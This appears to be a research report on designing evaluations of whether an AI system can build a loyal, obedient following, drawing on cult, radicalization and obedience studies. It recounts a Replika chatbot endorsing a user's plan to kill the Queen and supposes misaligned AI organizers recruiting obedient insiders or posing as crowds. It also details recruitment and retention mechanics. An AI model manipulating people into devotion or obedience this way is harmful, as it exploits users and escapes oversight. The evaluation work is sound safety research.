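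Large demands can make a group look more loyal by driving out its less committed members. Suppose a group has 30 devoted members and 70 casual ones, and its organizer asks everyone for a month's wages. If 60 of the casual members quit, the devoted share rises from 30% to 75% although nobody has become more devoted. A tester who surveys only the remaining members would credit the organizer with deepening their loyalty. To avoid this mistake, the tester has to include everyone who was a member at the start.

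### What happened when the prophecy failed

One famous study seemed to show that a following can survive even when its beliefs are plainly proved wrong. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on December 21 and would rescue believers by flying saucer. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. When the saucers failed to come, Martin said she had received a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. The psychologists' book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), reported that the group had shunned publicity beforehand and began to seek converts only after the saucers failed to come. The psychologists attributed this change to what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort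 of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts. People who had invested enough in the belief might relieve that discomfort by persuading others.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked the story against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and the UFO magazines of the time, and found it largely false. Martin's circle had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's chief follower, had published the prophecy in a magazine and lost a university job for preaching it. The group broke up within weeks after the date passed. By 1955 Martin was saying she had not really expected a physical pickup, and 24 volumes of her later teachings neither defend nor describe the prediction.

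The researchers also shaped the events they described. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he played along. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken belittled Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and declared that all doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the canceled flood. Another observer faked messages from extraterrestrials. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the membership.

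The historian Aaron Gulyas disputes part of Kelly's verdict. He told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, that Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened despite the failure, and that a flawed study does not sink the theory of cognitive dissonance. Gulyas is right about the theory, which has much other support. The disagreement about persistence is partly about what has to persist. The specific prophecy and the group were gone within months, but Martin went on channeling messages and later gathered new followers as Sister Thedra, apparently without telling them about 1954. A tester would have recorded a collapse by asking only about the prophecy, but unshaken faith by asking only about extraterrestrials.

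Other studies of failed predictions mostly point toward decline. Kelly cites research on a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which a failed prediction either brought no surge in recruiting or hurt recruiting. Reviews that found that many groups survived relied heavily on groups that still existed when they were studied.

Any trial of an AI organizer has a version of the Brother Henry problem, because research staff can influence the group they are studying. A moderator's encouraging post in a quiet group may be the reason it is still meeting a month later. Barker faced the opposite risk while living in Unification centers, since members could confide doubts to her that they dared not share with one another. A research team can reduce the problem by recording every staff contact with members and keeping that contact the same across conditions.

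### What should carry over to an AI organizer

An AI system trying to build a following would almost certainly also lose many people at every stage. The losses would probably be heavier than those Barker found, because opening a chat takes less commitment than giving up a weekend, and closing it is easier than moving out of a commune. But software can start with far more people. At Barker's rates, eight million first conversations would leave 40,000 lasting members.

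Software also seems able to provide intensive contact. Nichiren Shoshu members phoned Snow daily, at all hours, and expected him to attend about three meetings a week. A chatbot can keep up that level of contact with every user. Nobody knows whether a bond with a chatbot can replace one with a fellow believer, which both conversion studies found essential. A trial could test this by giving some people only the AI system and others the AI system plus a few committed members, then comparing how many in each group take actions that require sacrifice.

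An AI organizer has no existing friends to invite, so its first members have to be strangers, who made up only 18% of the converts in Snow and Phillips's study. Later members can bring their friends if the organizer gives them reasons to. A trial that enrolls strangers one at a time and keeps them apart will probably underestimate how far a following could spread, because it prevents recruitment through friends, which is how most recruits have joined.

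The findings on communes apply least to online groups. Land, shared meals and housing kept people in communes, and an online group offers none of these. Costly signals, such as giving up alcohol, also work less well when members can't see whether others have followed through. Payments and public posts are easier to check, so an AI organizer would have to rely on those to build trust among members, or get them to meet in person.

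## What radicalization research adds about belief, action and obedience

Radicalization researchers have had to treat belief and action separately because political extremists, unlike people who move into a commune, often hold their beliefs for years without acting on them. An evaluator who surveys an AI system's users about their devotion to it faces the same problem, because users who say they are devoted may never act on it.

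### Two pyramids

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several models described radicalization as a staircase that leads from grievance through extreme ideas to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, replace the staircase with two pyramids, each widest at the bottom:

| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal duty to take up violence | Breaks the law and targets civilians |
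| Upper middle | Justifies violence for the cause | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Lower middle | Believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Works for the cause legally |
| Base | Does not care | Does nothing |

People can skip levels in both pyramids, and someone near the top of one may be at the base of the other.

McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. The main evidence is that far more people justify violence in polls than take part in jihadist action. At least 5% of Muslims polled in the US and the UK said suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which comes to about 50,000 adults in each country. The number who have taken part in jihadist action is perhaps in the hundreds.

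That figure is rough, because it compares a poll estimate with a count of known offenders. Nobody followed the 50,000 to see what they did. Telling a pollster that an attack can be justified also differs greatly from feeling a duty to carry one out, and people who feel that duty may act much more often. But even if there were ten times as many offenders, about 90% of those 50,000 would still have done nothing. Psychologists have found similar gaps elsewhere. In one survey of college students, 91% reported having had homicidal thoughts.

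People also act without the belief. Some join a violent group to avenge a relative, stay with a friend, win status or escape their own problems. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman described people who took up the ideology only after friends or relatives had brought them into a militant group. Snow and Phillips similarly found that personal ties drew people into Nichiren Shoshu.

A test that measures only belief can therefore rank two AI systems in the wrong order. Suppose that system A raises the share of users who call it a wise leader from 10% to 30%, and none of them ever does anything for it. System B leaves opinions where they were, but 5% of its users deliver leaflets every Saturday because their friends in the group do. A survey would rank A as the more dangerous, though only B has people acting for it. (McCauley and Moskalenko's own questionnaire has separate scales for legal and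 illegal action, because intentions to do one and the other turned out to be distinct.)

Reading what members write may not help much either. One study that McCauley and Moskalenko cite coded the websites of 15 extremist groups and found little difference between groups that kept to legal activism and groups that broke the law. Only the terrorist groups' websites stood out, showing less complex reasoning and more concern with power.

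### Significance and devotion

Two theories try to explain why some people do act. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues start from the need for significance, meaning the desire to matter and be respected. Humiliation or failure can make this need acute. The person then encounters a narrative that presents violence for a cause as a way to restore their worth, and a network of people who believe the narrative rewards them for living by it.

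Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski tested the theory in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (2017), using records of 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Offenders who had suffered economic or social setbacks were more likely to have used violence, as were those with radicalized friends. Radicalized relatives made no clear difference. Since everyone in the data had committed a crime, the study can help explain why some offenders turn violent, but it can't explain why most people who lose a job or a partner never offend. McCauley and Moskalenko doubt that the theory differs much from the older idea that people turn aggressive when their status is lower than they think it should be.

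A chatbot could easily supply the first two ingredients by telling users that they have been chosen and for what purpose. The network would be harder to supply because users talk to the chatbot in private.

The anthropologist Scott Atran and colleagues study "devoted actors", people who hold a sacred value and whose sense of self has merged with a group. A sacred value is one they refuse to trade for money or comfort, and psychologists call the merging identity fusion. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked 601 Israeli settlers about hypothetical peace deals that involved giving up land. Settlers who held the land sacred were more hostile to a deal when it came with a large payment. Measuring loyalty by finding the price at which a follower would leave could therefore fail with such people, because the offer itself may strengthen their commitment.

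*Brothers in Arms* (Whitehouse, McQuinn and colleagues, 2014) measured fusion in a 2011 survey of 179 members of Libyan revolutionary battalions. When they had to choose the group they were most fused with, 45% of frontline fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of those who had only provided logistical support. A single survey can't show whether fused men volunteered for the front or fighting together fused them. If shared danger is the main cause of fusion, an AI system whose followers never face danger together will have difficulty producing devoted actors.

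### Recruitment online

Extremists rarely seem to stay entirely online. *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) examined 223 people convicted of terrorism in the UK. Those who had also met fellow extremists in person were more likely to have used the internet to learn about their planned activity. The sample leaves out people who read the same material but were never convicted, and probably some who had only online contacts and never committed a crime.

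The path to action varies in length. The psychologist John Horgan says it is usually gradual, going from legal activism through small favors, such as carrying messages, to violence. Humam al-Balawi, who bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan, had posted jihadist messages online for months and acted only after Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. The American anti-abortion terrorist Clayton Waagner turned to action suddenly, in grief, while holding his stillborn granddaughter. A twelve-week trial of an AI organizer could end before a gradual process got very far, and would probably catch a sudden turn only by luck.

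In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) call for more research on how people perceive mass opinion, since that perception can encourage or discourage political violence. A network of AI personas posing as a crowd could shift that perception without recruiting anyone.

### Obeying a machine

Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment is still the standard measure of obedience. A researcher told volunteers to give a man in another room stronger and stronger electric shocks. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 (65%) continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

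The share of volunteers who gave the maximum shock ranged from 0% to 92.5% across Milgram's variations, according to FORRT's teaching resource *Obedience to Authority*. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of these variations, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% did so. The rate depended on, among other things, how legitimate, directive and physically close the experimenter was, and whether other people pressed the volunteer to refuse. A chatbot is physically absent, which might weaken its authority, but a user alone with it has nobody nearby who refuses.

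In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a robot played the experimenter for 20 people and a professor did so for 20 others. The shocks stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 people in each group pressed all ten buttons. With groups this small, the study could have missed a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction. Stopping at 150 volts makes a difference even harder to detect, because nearly everyone obeys up to that point. In a later experiment, reported in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people in the standard role pressed all ten buttons.

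Other experiments use embarrassing tasks instead of shocks. In *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019) had either an animated character or a woman on video give 60 women up to 18 instructions, such as imitating a monkey or throwing a coffee cup on the floor. The character had as much authority as the woman. The researchers also cite an earlier study with eight such tasks, in which 76% of people did everything a robot asked and 77% did everything a human asked.

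The largest experiment comes closest to obedience in Weber's sense, because it gave people a command and no reason to follow it. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans 20 coins worth 10 cents each, which vanished at one per second. Participants could stop the clock at any time and keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait for a signal, and waiting cost them $1.20. The rule was obeyed by 64.3% of participants when it came from ChatGPT and 63.9% when it came from another person on the same survey site.

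Participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to the other person (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale) but obeyed both equally often. However, they never talked with ChatGPT. They read one sentence naming it as the author of a rule in an experiment, and many people may follow any rule they are given in an experiment. A test of an AI organizer therefore needs a comparison group that gets the same request from a stranger. If 64% of people comply in both groups, the organizer has no special authority.

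People have been much less likely to obey a machine than a human when the work is long and dull. In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) asked people to rename computer files, in batches that grew from ten to thousands, and pressed them to continue when they wanted to stop. With a human in charge, 86% kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with between 38% and 50% for three different robots.

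| Task | Obeyed a human | Obeyed a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Giving shocks up to 150 volts | 90% | 90% |
| Eight embarrassing tasks | 77% | 76% |
| Waiting for a signal at a cost of $1.20 | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Renaming files for up to 80 minutes | 86% | 38–50% |

According to an explanation that Schneeberger and colleagues cite, the result with tedious work was poor because participants felt committed to the human experimenter but not to the robot. If that is right, the equal rates in short experiments are a bad guide to followings, which depend on people doing dull things for months. However, these robots were far less capable than current language models, and a chatbot that remembers and thanks its users might create some of the missing commitment.

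An AI system might also lose authority by being friendly. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes research suggesting that people may like a personable AI system more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. But Suri and colleagues found that people who felt closer to a rule's author, human or AI, were more willing to comply at any given level of compliance by others. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet tested whether months of attachment to a chatbot make users more obedient.

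There is also little research on whether people obey a chatbot that tells them to do wrong. In the last of six studies in *When Humans Obey AI*, a chatbot running on GPT-4o instructed participants to cheat in a die-rolling game. Participants who had scored higher on a questionnaire about deferring to AI cheated more.

### The case of Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle approached Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent the previous three weeks discussing this aim with Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika.

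According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), Chail conceived his plan in early 2021, principally to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He applied for military and police jobs partly to get closer to the royal family, and he bought the crossbow on November 9. He joined Replika on December 2 and told Sarai three days later that he was an assassin. These dates rule out Gizmodo's account, based on reports from the court hearing, that Chail began to form a plan only after Sarai called his purpose "very wise".

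Some of Sarai's replies encouraged Chail's plan, while others encouraged him to live. On December 11 it wrote that his purpose was to live. On December 22 he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and it replied that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve it wrote that it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. Chail later told police that he had given himself up because he remembered the message about living, and the judge accepted this explanation.

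Two of the three psychiatrists thought Chail had been psychotic, but the third, instructed by the prosecution, did not. The third did think the chatbot's support might have strengthened Chail's intentions, and one of the other two considered him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offense but had first thought of killing the Queen before he became ill. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years' custody, to begin in a secure hospital.

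Chail brought the plan to Sarai, his chatbot companion, and looked for approval, so this was not a case of obedience. The chatbot may have affected the plan's timing, his resolve, his readiness to die (he told a psychiatrist that joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive) and his decision to stop. We can't tell from one case what he would have done without it, and much of the evidence is his own account, some of it given while he was ill. The case does show that a companion can endorse a violent plan in one conversation and discourage it in another, with the same user in the same month, so a tester who samples only one conversation could see either response.

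### Why individual violence is hard to predict

Chail lived at home and told his family he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. He wrote that he had lied to almost everyone except Sarai. Even an observer with full access to his life would have found mostly things common among people who never hurt anyone, such as loneliness, rejection by employers and low mood.

Most research on terrorists begins after an attack, so it finds these traits in nearly every case but can't show how many harmless people share them. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a rare study in which Bartlett, Birdwell and King (2010) compared 58 terrorists with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals. Both groups felt excluded, distrusted the government and hated Western foreign policy, and many people in both had been through an identity crisis. The nonviolent radicals were more likely to have gone to university, held a job and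 joined protests. These differences are too weak to predict whether an individual will become violent. Violence is also so rare that even an accurate test would mostly flag people who would never commit it.

Means and opportunity may matter more than motive. Al-Balawi's opinions were public for months, but he became dangerous when an intelligence service gave him a way to reach the base. Personality also seems to be a weak predictor of obedience. Milgram looked for a personality type behind obedience and did not find one. In a later experiment, more agreeable people gave stronger shocks, whereas *When Humans Obey AI* links deference to AI with being less agreeable.

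Changing the circumstances, on the other hand, took obedience in Milgram's experiments from almost nobody to almost everybody. An evaluator will therefore do better to estimate how many members of a group would comply under given conditions than to guess which members would. A trial could vary whether the AI system or another member makes a request, whether the group can see who has complied, and whether anyone openly refuses.

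## Choosing measures of loyalty, community, obedience and persistence

A test of a following needs both a questionnaire and a behavioral measure for each property, because people's actions often don't match their beliefs. Questionnaires can detect a feeling before anyone acts on it, while behavioral measures show what people will give up but rarely show their reasons.

| Property | Questionnaire | Behavioral measure |
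|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Identity fusion scale, about the AI system or its cause | Money given up and hours worked |
| Community | The same scale, about the other members | Ties between members that do not pass through the organizer |
| Obedience | Activism and Radicalism Intention Scales | Compliance with a ladder of harmless requests |
| Persistence | The fusion scale again, after the organizer has gone | Survival curve and activity after a withdrawal test |

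### Loyalty

*On the Nature of Identity Fusion* (Gómez, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2011) measures how far people feel merged with a group by asking them to rate seven statements from 0 to 6. Some statements are about feeling at one with the group, and others are about the group and the member giving each other strength. The original respondents rated their country, but an evaluator could substitute an AI system or its cause. *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) describes research on fusion with a political leader, in which Republicans who were fused with Donald Trump were the most willing to persecute minorities and opponents if he called for it.

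The scale is fairly reliable. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to different items agree, was 0.84 (the maximum is 1). When 620 Spanish students answered again after six months, their two scores correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.44 for a standard questionnaire about identifying with a group. Students with higher scores were more likely to say, six months later, that they would fight and die for Spain.

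Most of the evidence concerns what people say they would do. Varmann and colleagues pooled 90 studies with 36,880 participants and found a correlation of about 0.50 between identity fusion and extreme support for a group. They think this figure is probably inflated, and most of the studies measured stated willingness at the same time as fusion. The fusion scale did not predict such support significantly better than an older questionnaire, which includes a question about whether criticism of the group feels like a personal insult. Someone who likes to agree with dramatic statements would score high on both questionnaires.

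Research on AI companions often uses a simpler version with pictures. In *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) and *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), users chose among seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, with one circle for the user and one for the AI. A high score shows only attachment. The candidate questions in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) come a little closer to loyalty. They cover buying merchandise related to the AI and introducing the AI to real-life friends. Such introductions could be an early sign of recruitment.

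Money given up is the simplest behavioral measure. Testers could give every participant £20 to keep, and weeks later the organizer could invite them to donate some of it to the cause. The stake in Google DeepMind's donation task was only about $3, which is probably too little to distinguish a follower from a generous stranger. Gifts are misleading if testers ignore income, since £10 is a much bigger sacrifice for a student than for a surgeon. Hours worked are biased too, because retired people have more time to give. It helps to record both money and hours. It also helps to have a stranger send the same appeal to a comparison group, because some people give to every appeal, and their gifts don't show loyalty to this one.

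### Community

Members can rate the same seven fusion statements about one another, and their answers may differ from those about the system. Varmann and colleagues describe a study in which bad news about Spain, such as a corruption scandal in the royal family, weakened Spaniards' ties to the country but not to their fellow Spaniards. Followers of an AI system might similarly lose faith in it after a failure but stay together.

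The scale is misleading when people feel close to members they have never dealt with. People can fuse with a country of millions of strangers, so a chatbot user could probably fuse with a community that they know only from the chatbot's descriptions and whose supposed members might not all be human.

Counting the ties between members that do not pass through the organizer avoids this problem. Such ties include direct messages, phone calls and meetings that the organizer did not arrange. If m pairs of members are in regular contact in a group of n people, then

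density = 2m ÷ [n(n − 1)]

A group of 25 has 300 possible pairs. If 45 of them talk every week, the density is 15%. If the members talk to the AI system all day but never to one another, the density is zero.

Density can also mislead. Those 45 pairs could be ten friends who all know one another, with the other 15 members isolated, so testers should also report how many members have any ties. Testers should leave out friendships that began before the trial. Since members may talk on private apps, testers also need to ask them whom they have been in touch with.

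### Obedience

*Measuring Political Mobilization*, by Moskalenko and McCauley (2009), introduced the Activism and Radicalism Intention Scales, which measure how far people say they would go for a group. Four items concern legal activism, such as donating to or volunteering for an organization that fights for the group's rights. The other four concern radicalism, such as continuing to support the organization if it sometimes used violence, or attacking police officers seen beating members of the group. The answers formed these two clusters among American students, Ukrainian students and a representative sample of American adults. *The Activism and Radicalism Intention Scales (ARIS)*, by Opozda-Suder, Łopatkiewicz and Michel (2025), tested a Polish version on 767 students.

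Intentions are less closely linked to action for radicalism than for activism. Among the American adults, past legal activism correlated with activist intentions at 0.50, but past illegal activism correlated with radical intentions at only 0.22. The second figure may be too low, because only 26 people reported any illegal activism and the questions about the past covered any group, not just the one the person had chosen. Both figures rely on self-reports, and the study did not follow anyone to see who acted later. Moskalenko and McCauley defend intentions as a useful proxy for action by citing research in which people's intentions to recycle newspapers predicted whether they did so over the next two weeks. But recycling carries no risk of arrest, so intentions may predict it better than they predict illegal activism.

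A high radicalism score may not reflect loyalty to a particular cause either. The Ukrainian students answered once about their country and once about their political party. Their radical intentions for the two correlated at 0.81, compared with 0.47 for their activist intentions. Some people may be more willing than others to break the law for anything they care about. Testers should therefore also ask about an unrelated group, and do so before the trial starts.

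The items also measure what people would do for their group whether or not anyone told them to, and they don't mention the organizer. Testers could add "if the organizer asked", but would have to validate the new wording.

The behavioral measure is a series of harmless, increasingly demanding requests. An organizer of river volunteers might ask for a one-minute poll, then ten minutes of labeling photographs, then an hour of picking up litter, then a whole Saturday. At each step, testers randomize whether the request comes with a reason and whether it comes from the organizer or a stranger. If 70% of members give an hour when the organizer asks without a reason, and 55% do when a stranger asks without one, the organizer's authority accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points.

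People who have agreed to something small may find it harder to refuse something larger, so the ladder could create some of the obedience it is supposed to measure. Testers can check this by starting some members halfway up the ladder. They also can't assume that someone who gives up a Saturday to pick up litter would lie or steal for the organizer. In Moskalenko and McCauley's samples, only 11% to 33% of people with activist intentions also had radical ones.

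### Persistence

Repeating the fusion scale after the organizer has gone shows whether the feeling lasts, but people who have left the group rarely answer. A correlation of 0.71 between two sets of scores means that people mostly kept their order. The correlation would be the same if everyone's score fell by two points, so testers also need to report the change in the average.

A survival curve shows the share of people who are still active at each time t after joining:

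S(t) = members still active at time t ÷ everyone who joined

The curve starts at 100% and falls as people leave. Testers have to define "active" in advance, for example as one contribution to the cause in the past two weeks. If opening the app counts, people who open it only out of habit will be counted as persistent followers.

Some people will have joined shortly before the trial ends, and nobody knows how long they will stay. Treating them as having left would make the curve fall too fast. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, is to calculate the share of members who stay through each week, counting only those still under observation, and multiply the weekly shares together. The area under the complete curve is the mean stay. The curve's shape also matters, because a group that lost 70% of its members in the first week and none since has better prospects than one that lost 70% steadily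 over six months.

The mean stay also determines whether members replace themselves. The recruitment ratio can be written in weekly terms:

R = recruits per member per week × mean weeks of membership

If each member brings in 0.02 people a week, or one every 50 weeks, and stays for 26 weeks on average, then each brings in an average of R = 0.02 × 26 = 0.52 people before leaving. A hundred members bring in 52, who bring in 27, who bring in 14. About 208 people will have belonged by the end, including the original hundred, and the group shrinks to nothing unless someone recruits from outside. At the same weekly rate, members would have to stay 50 weeks on average for R to equal 1.

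An organizer who keeps recruiting outsiders can hide a low ratio. If the organizer brought in ten people a week, the same group would level off at 10 × 26 ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 540 members. It would stay near that size for as long as the organizer kept recruiting, so a large and stable membership is poor evidence that members are spreading the cause themselves.

A short trial can't measure R directly. In twelve weeks, a member who recruits at this rate brings in at most 0.24 people, so the rest of R has to be extrapolated. The rate may also fall as members run out of friends to ask.

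In a withdrawal test, the team removes the organizer and counts the activities members continue. Activity may rise in the first week because members are protesting, or fall because they are waiting for instructions that no longer come. Counts after one, four and twelve weeks would separate these reactions from lasting behavior.

### Three organizers compared

Suppose a river charity has a list of 3,000 people who have never volunteered. It randomly assigns 1,000 to an AI organizer, 1,000 to a human organizer, and 1,000 to a plain newsletter with the dates of cleanups. After six months it withdraws the organizers and stops the newsletter, but keeps the dates on its website so that anyone can still take part. All numbers in this example are invented.

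| Out of 1,000 people invited | AI organizer | Human organizer | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 300 | 120 | 250 |
| Active at six months | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Gave up a full weekend when asked | 18 | 30 | 10 |
| Active eight weeks after withdrawal | 12 | 48 | 30 |

The AI organizer ranks first on joining and on activity at six months, second on costly action, and last on activity after withdrawal. After it was withdrawn, 13% of its active members carried on, compared with 80% of the human organizer's and 75% of the newsletter's. Selective reporting could therefore make the system look like a brilliant organizer if a company published only the first two rows, or useless if a critic published only the last.

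The ranking also depends on the denominator. Half of the people who joined the human organizer were still active at six months, compared with 30% of those who joined the AI system, even though the AI system had more active members. The share of active members who gave up a weekend was 50% for the human organizer, 25% for the newsletter and 20% for the AI system.

The newsletter is the baseline for what would have happened with almost no organizing. The AI organizer had 50 more active members than the newsletter at six months, but 18 fewer after withdrawal. This may be because its members relied on its reminders and never learned to look up the dates. They may also have come for the conversation and cared little about the river.

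Some of these differences are less certain than they look. The gap of 30 to 18 in costly actions could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero even if all 3,000 people acted independently. The counts also aren't adjusted for the cost of inviting people. If the AI system could invite 20,000 people for what the human organizer spends on 1,000, the same rates would give it 360 costly actions to the human's 30, and 240 lasting volunteers to the human's 48.

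### Why a profile is better than a single score

Combining the measures into one convenient "following score" requires deciding how much each property counts. That depends on the threat, since a company wants loyal customers while a misaligned system may need only one obedient insider. An average also lets a high value on one property make up for a zero on another, so a large fan club that takes no orders could get the same score as a small group that obeys every request. Multiplying the values would avoid this, but a low product wouldn't show which property was missing.

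Evaluators should instead report all four properties, with the number of people each figure is based on and the results for the comparison groups. The main objection is that a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a yes-or-no answer. The developer can still get one by setting a threshold in advance for whichever measures fit the threat.

Reporting a profile of several measures makes it easier to pick out a convenient result. If a system has no real effect on any of ten independent measures, testing each at the usual 5% error rate gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one false positive. A team should therefore name its main measure before the trial and treat unexpected results on the others as findings to retest.

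### Ruling out usefulness, habit, payment and politeness

People may keep using a product because it is useful, without being devoted to it. The best check is to offer members a different AI system that does the same jobs equally well but has a new name and no shared history with them. Members who switch readily were using the original system because it was useful. A few of those who stay may do so only because moving their files is a nuisance, so the testers should move the files for them.

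Testers can distinguish habit from devotion by turning off notifications for two weeks, or making everyone log in again, and seeing who makes the effort to return. Someone who used the system every evening but doesn't notice that it has gone quiet was using it out of habit. Questionnaires that mix behavior with feeling don't help much with this distinction. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for instance, measures chatbot use by averaging daily time, the number of chatbots a person uses and how emotionally connected the person feels. That may be fine for studying overall involvement, but a heavy user with no feelings for the chatbot could get the same score as a devoted user with little free time.

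Participants in a long trial usually expect payment. Testers should pay them for answering surveys, and pay the same amount whether or not they do anything for the group. Testers can also randomly assign participants different amounts. If people who get £40 a month work more hours for the cause than people who get £20, the payment is causing some of the activity.

Politeness toward researchers is harder to remove. Participants often guess what a study is about and try to be helpful, which inflates questionnaire scores and compliance. A comparison group that has the same contact with the researchers cancels out some of this inflation. Having an outside charity collect donations and give the team only the totals for each condition also reduces it.

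Another way to avoid asking people about their devotion is to estimate it from what they write to one another. *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)* (2025) proposes a method for this, but reports that the fusion module of an earlier text-based tool had essentially no correlation with the questionnaire (−0.02). Testers should check any such method against the questionnaire in their own group before relying on it.

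### Devotion and healthy commitment

Testers need to measure how a group treats its members as well as how much they give. Someone who has volunteered at a hospice every weekend for ten years would score high on almost all the measures above, but so would someone in a group that is ruining its members.

*The Group Psychological Abuse Scale* (Chambers, Langone and colleagues, 1994) has 28 items that people rate from 1 to 5, for a total between 28 and 140. The items are divided equally among four parts. The first covers compliance, such as whether leaders make members' decisions for them, and the second covers exploitation, such as whether the group approves of breaking the law for its goals. The third, labeled "mind control", covers matters such as whether people stay because the group has deceived them. The fourth covers anxious dependency, such as a belief that leaving means damnation. Internal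 consistency (alpha) ranged from 0.70 to 0.81 across the four parts.

There is some evidence that the scale can distinguish between groups. In *An Investigation of a Reputedly Psychologically Abusive Group That Targets College Students*, Langone compared 15 former members of the Boston Church of Christ movement with 23 graduates of a mainstream campus ministry and 19 former Catholics. The former Boston members averaged above 100, compared with about 65 for the former Catholics and 46 for the graduates. The former Catholics had also left their church, so resentment toward a former group is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the samples were very small, and Langone helped design the scale.

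The larger problem is that Chambers and colleagues built the scale from the answers of 308 former members, most of whom had contacted organizations that give out information about cults. *Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale*, which presents a newer alternative, relied on 138 self-identified former members of abusive groups. In a trial of an AI organizer, most of the people answering would be current members, who may see the group very differently. Gasde (1997) asked 61 former members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, a controversial American religious group, and found that they had not perceived it as abusive before they got involved. Testers should question both the people who stay and the people who leave, and specify which period they are asking about.

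Several items also fit AI followings badly. Recruiting, raising money and seeking political goals all count toward exploitation, although Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that a benign movement may do all three. An online group would score low on living together, however tightly it controlled its members. ICSA, an association that studies cults, recommends a slightly modified version of the scale and reports a cut-off of 74, above which a former member's experience probably counts as abusive. It also warns against using the scores to classify groups. A high score gives an evaluator reason to look at the individual answers and investigate.

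Behavior can also help distinguish devotion to the organizer from commitment to the cause. A person committed to a cause usually cares whether a task serves it. Testers could have the organizer ask river volunteers to do something harmless and useless, such as copying out last year's newsletters by hand. Volunteers devoted to the organizer are more likely to start copying than those who are there for the river, who will probably ask why. Testers could also tell members something the organizer had left out, such as who profits from their work, and record how many still want to take part.

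What happens when members leave is just as informative. Testers can offer every member a month off and record whether the organizer pressures those who accept to come back, whether other members stop speaking to them, and what money or housing they lose. A volunteer at a good hospice could probably take a month off without any of these consequences.

Testers should also measure members' lives outside the group. *Living with AI Companions* links sustained AI companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Members of a following may see far more of one another while losing touch with family and old friends, so testers should count contacts outside the group separately from those within it. They should also compare the change in outside contacts with that in the newsletter group, since people lose touch with old friends for other reasons too.

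## Ethical limits on testing people

A trial in which an AI organizer fully succeeded would leave participants giving up money and time for it, obeying it and finding it hard to stop, which is the harm evaluators run such trials to prevent.

Medicine faces a similar problem in challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to research that deliberately exposes people or communities to risks such as deception. In a medical trial, doctors can use the lowest dose that works, treat volunteers who fall ill and isolate them while they are infectious. Nobody knows how little exposure to an AI organizer would produce a measurable following, or how to treat devotion, and participants can't be isolated because the trial works only if they mix with other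 people.

### Where research ethics and realism conflict

Participants have to agree beforehand, knowing the purpose and the risks. But people who know that a chatbot will try to win their loyalty may be on guard, which real recruits usually aren't. The chatbot may also change what participants want, so the fact that someone is still taking part in week ten is poor evidence that they still consent. A person outside the research team should ask them again, away from the system, whether they do.

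According to Sen and colleagues, US rules let a review board waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, the research couldn't practicably be done without it, and participants get further information afterwards where appropriate. Researchers can plausibly claim minimal risk for a bot that hands out Reddit awards, as in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), but not for an AI organizer that they expect to produce devotion.

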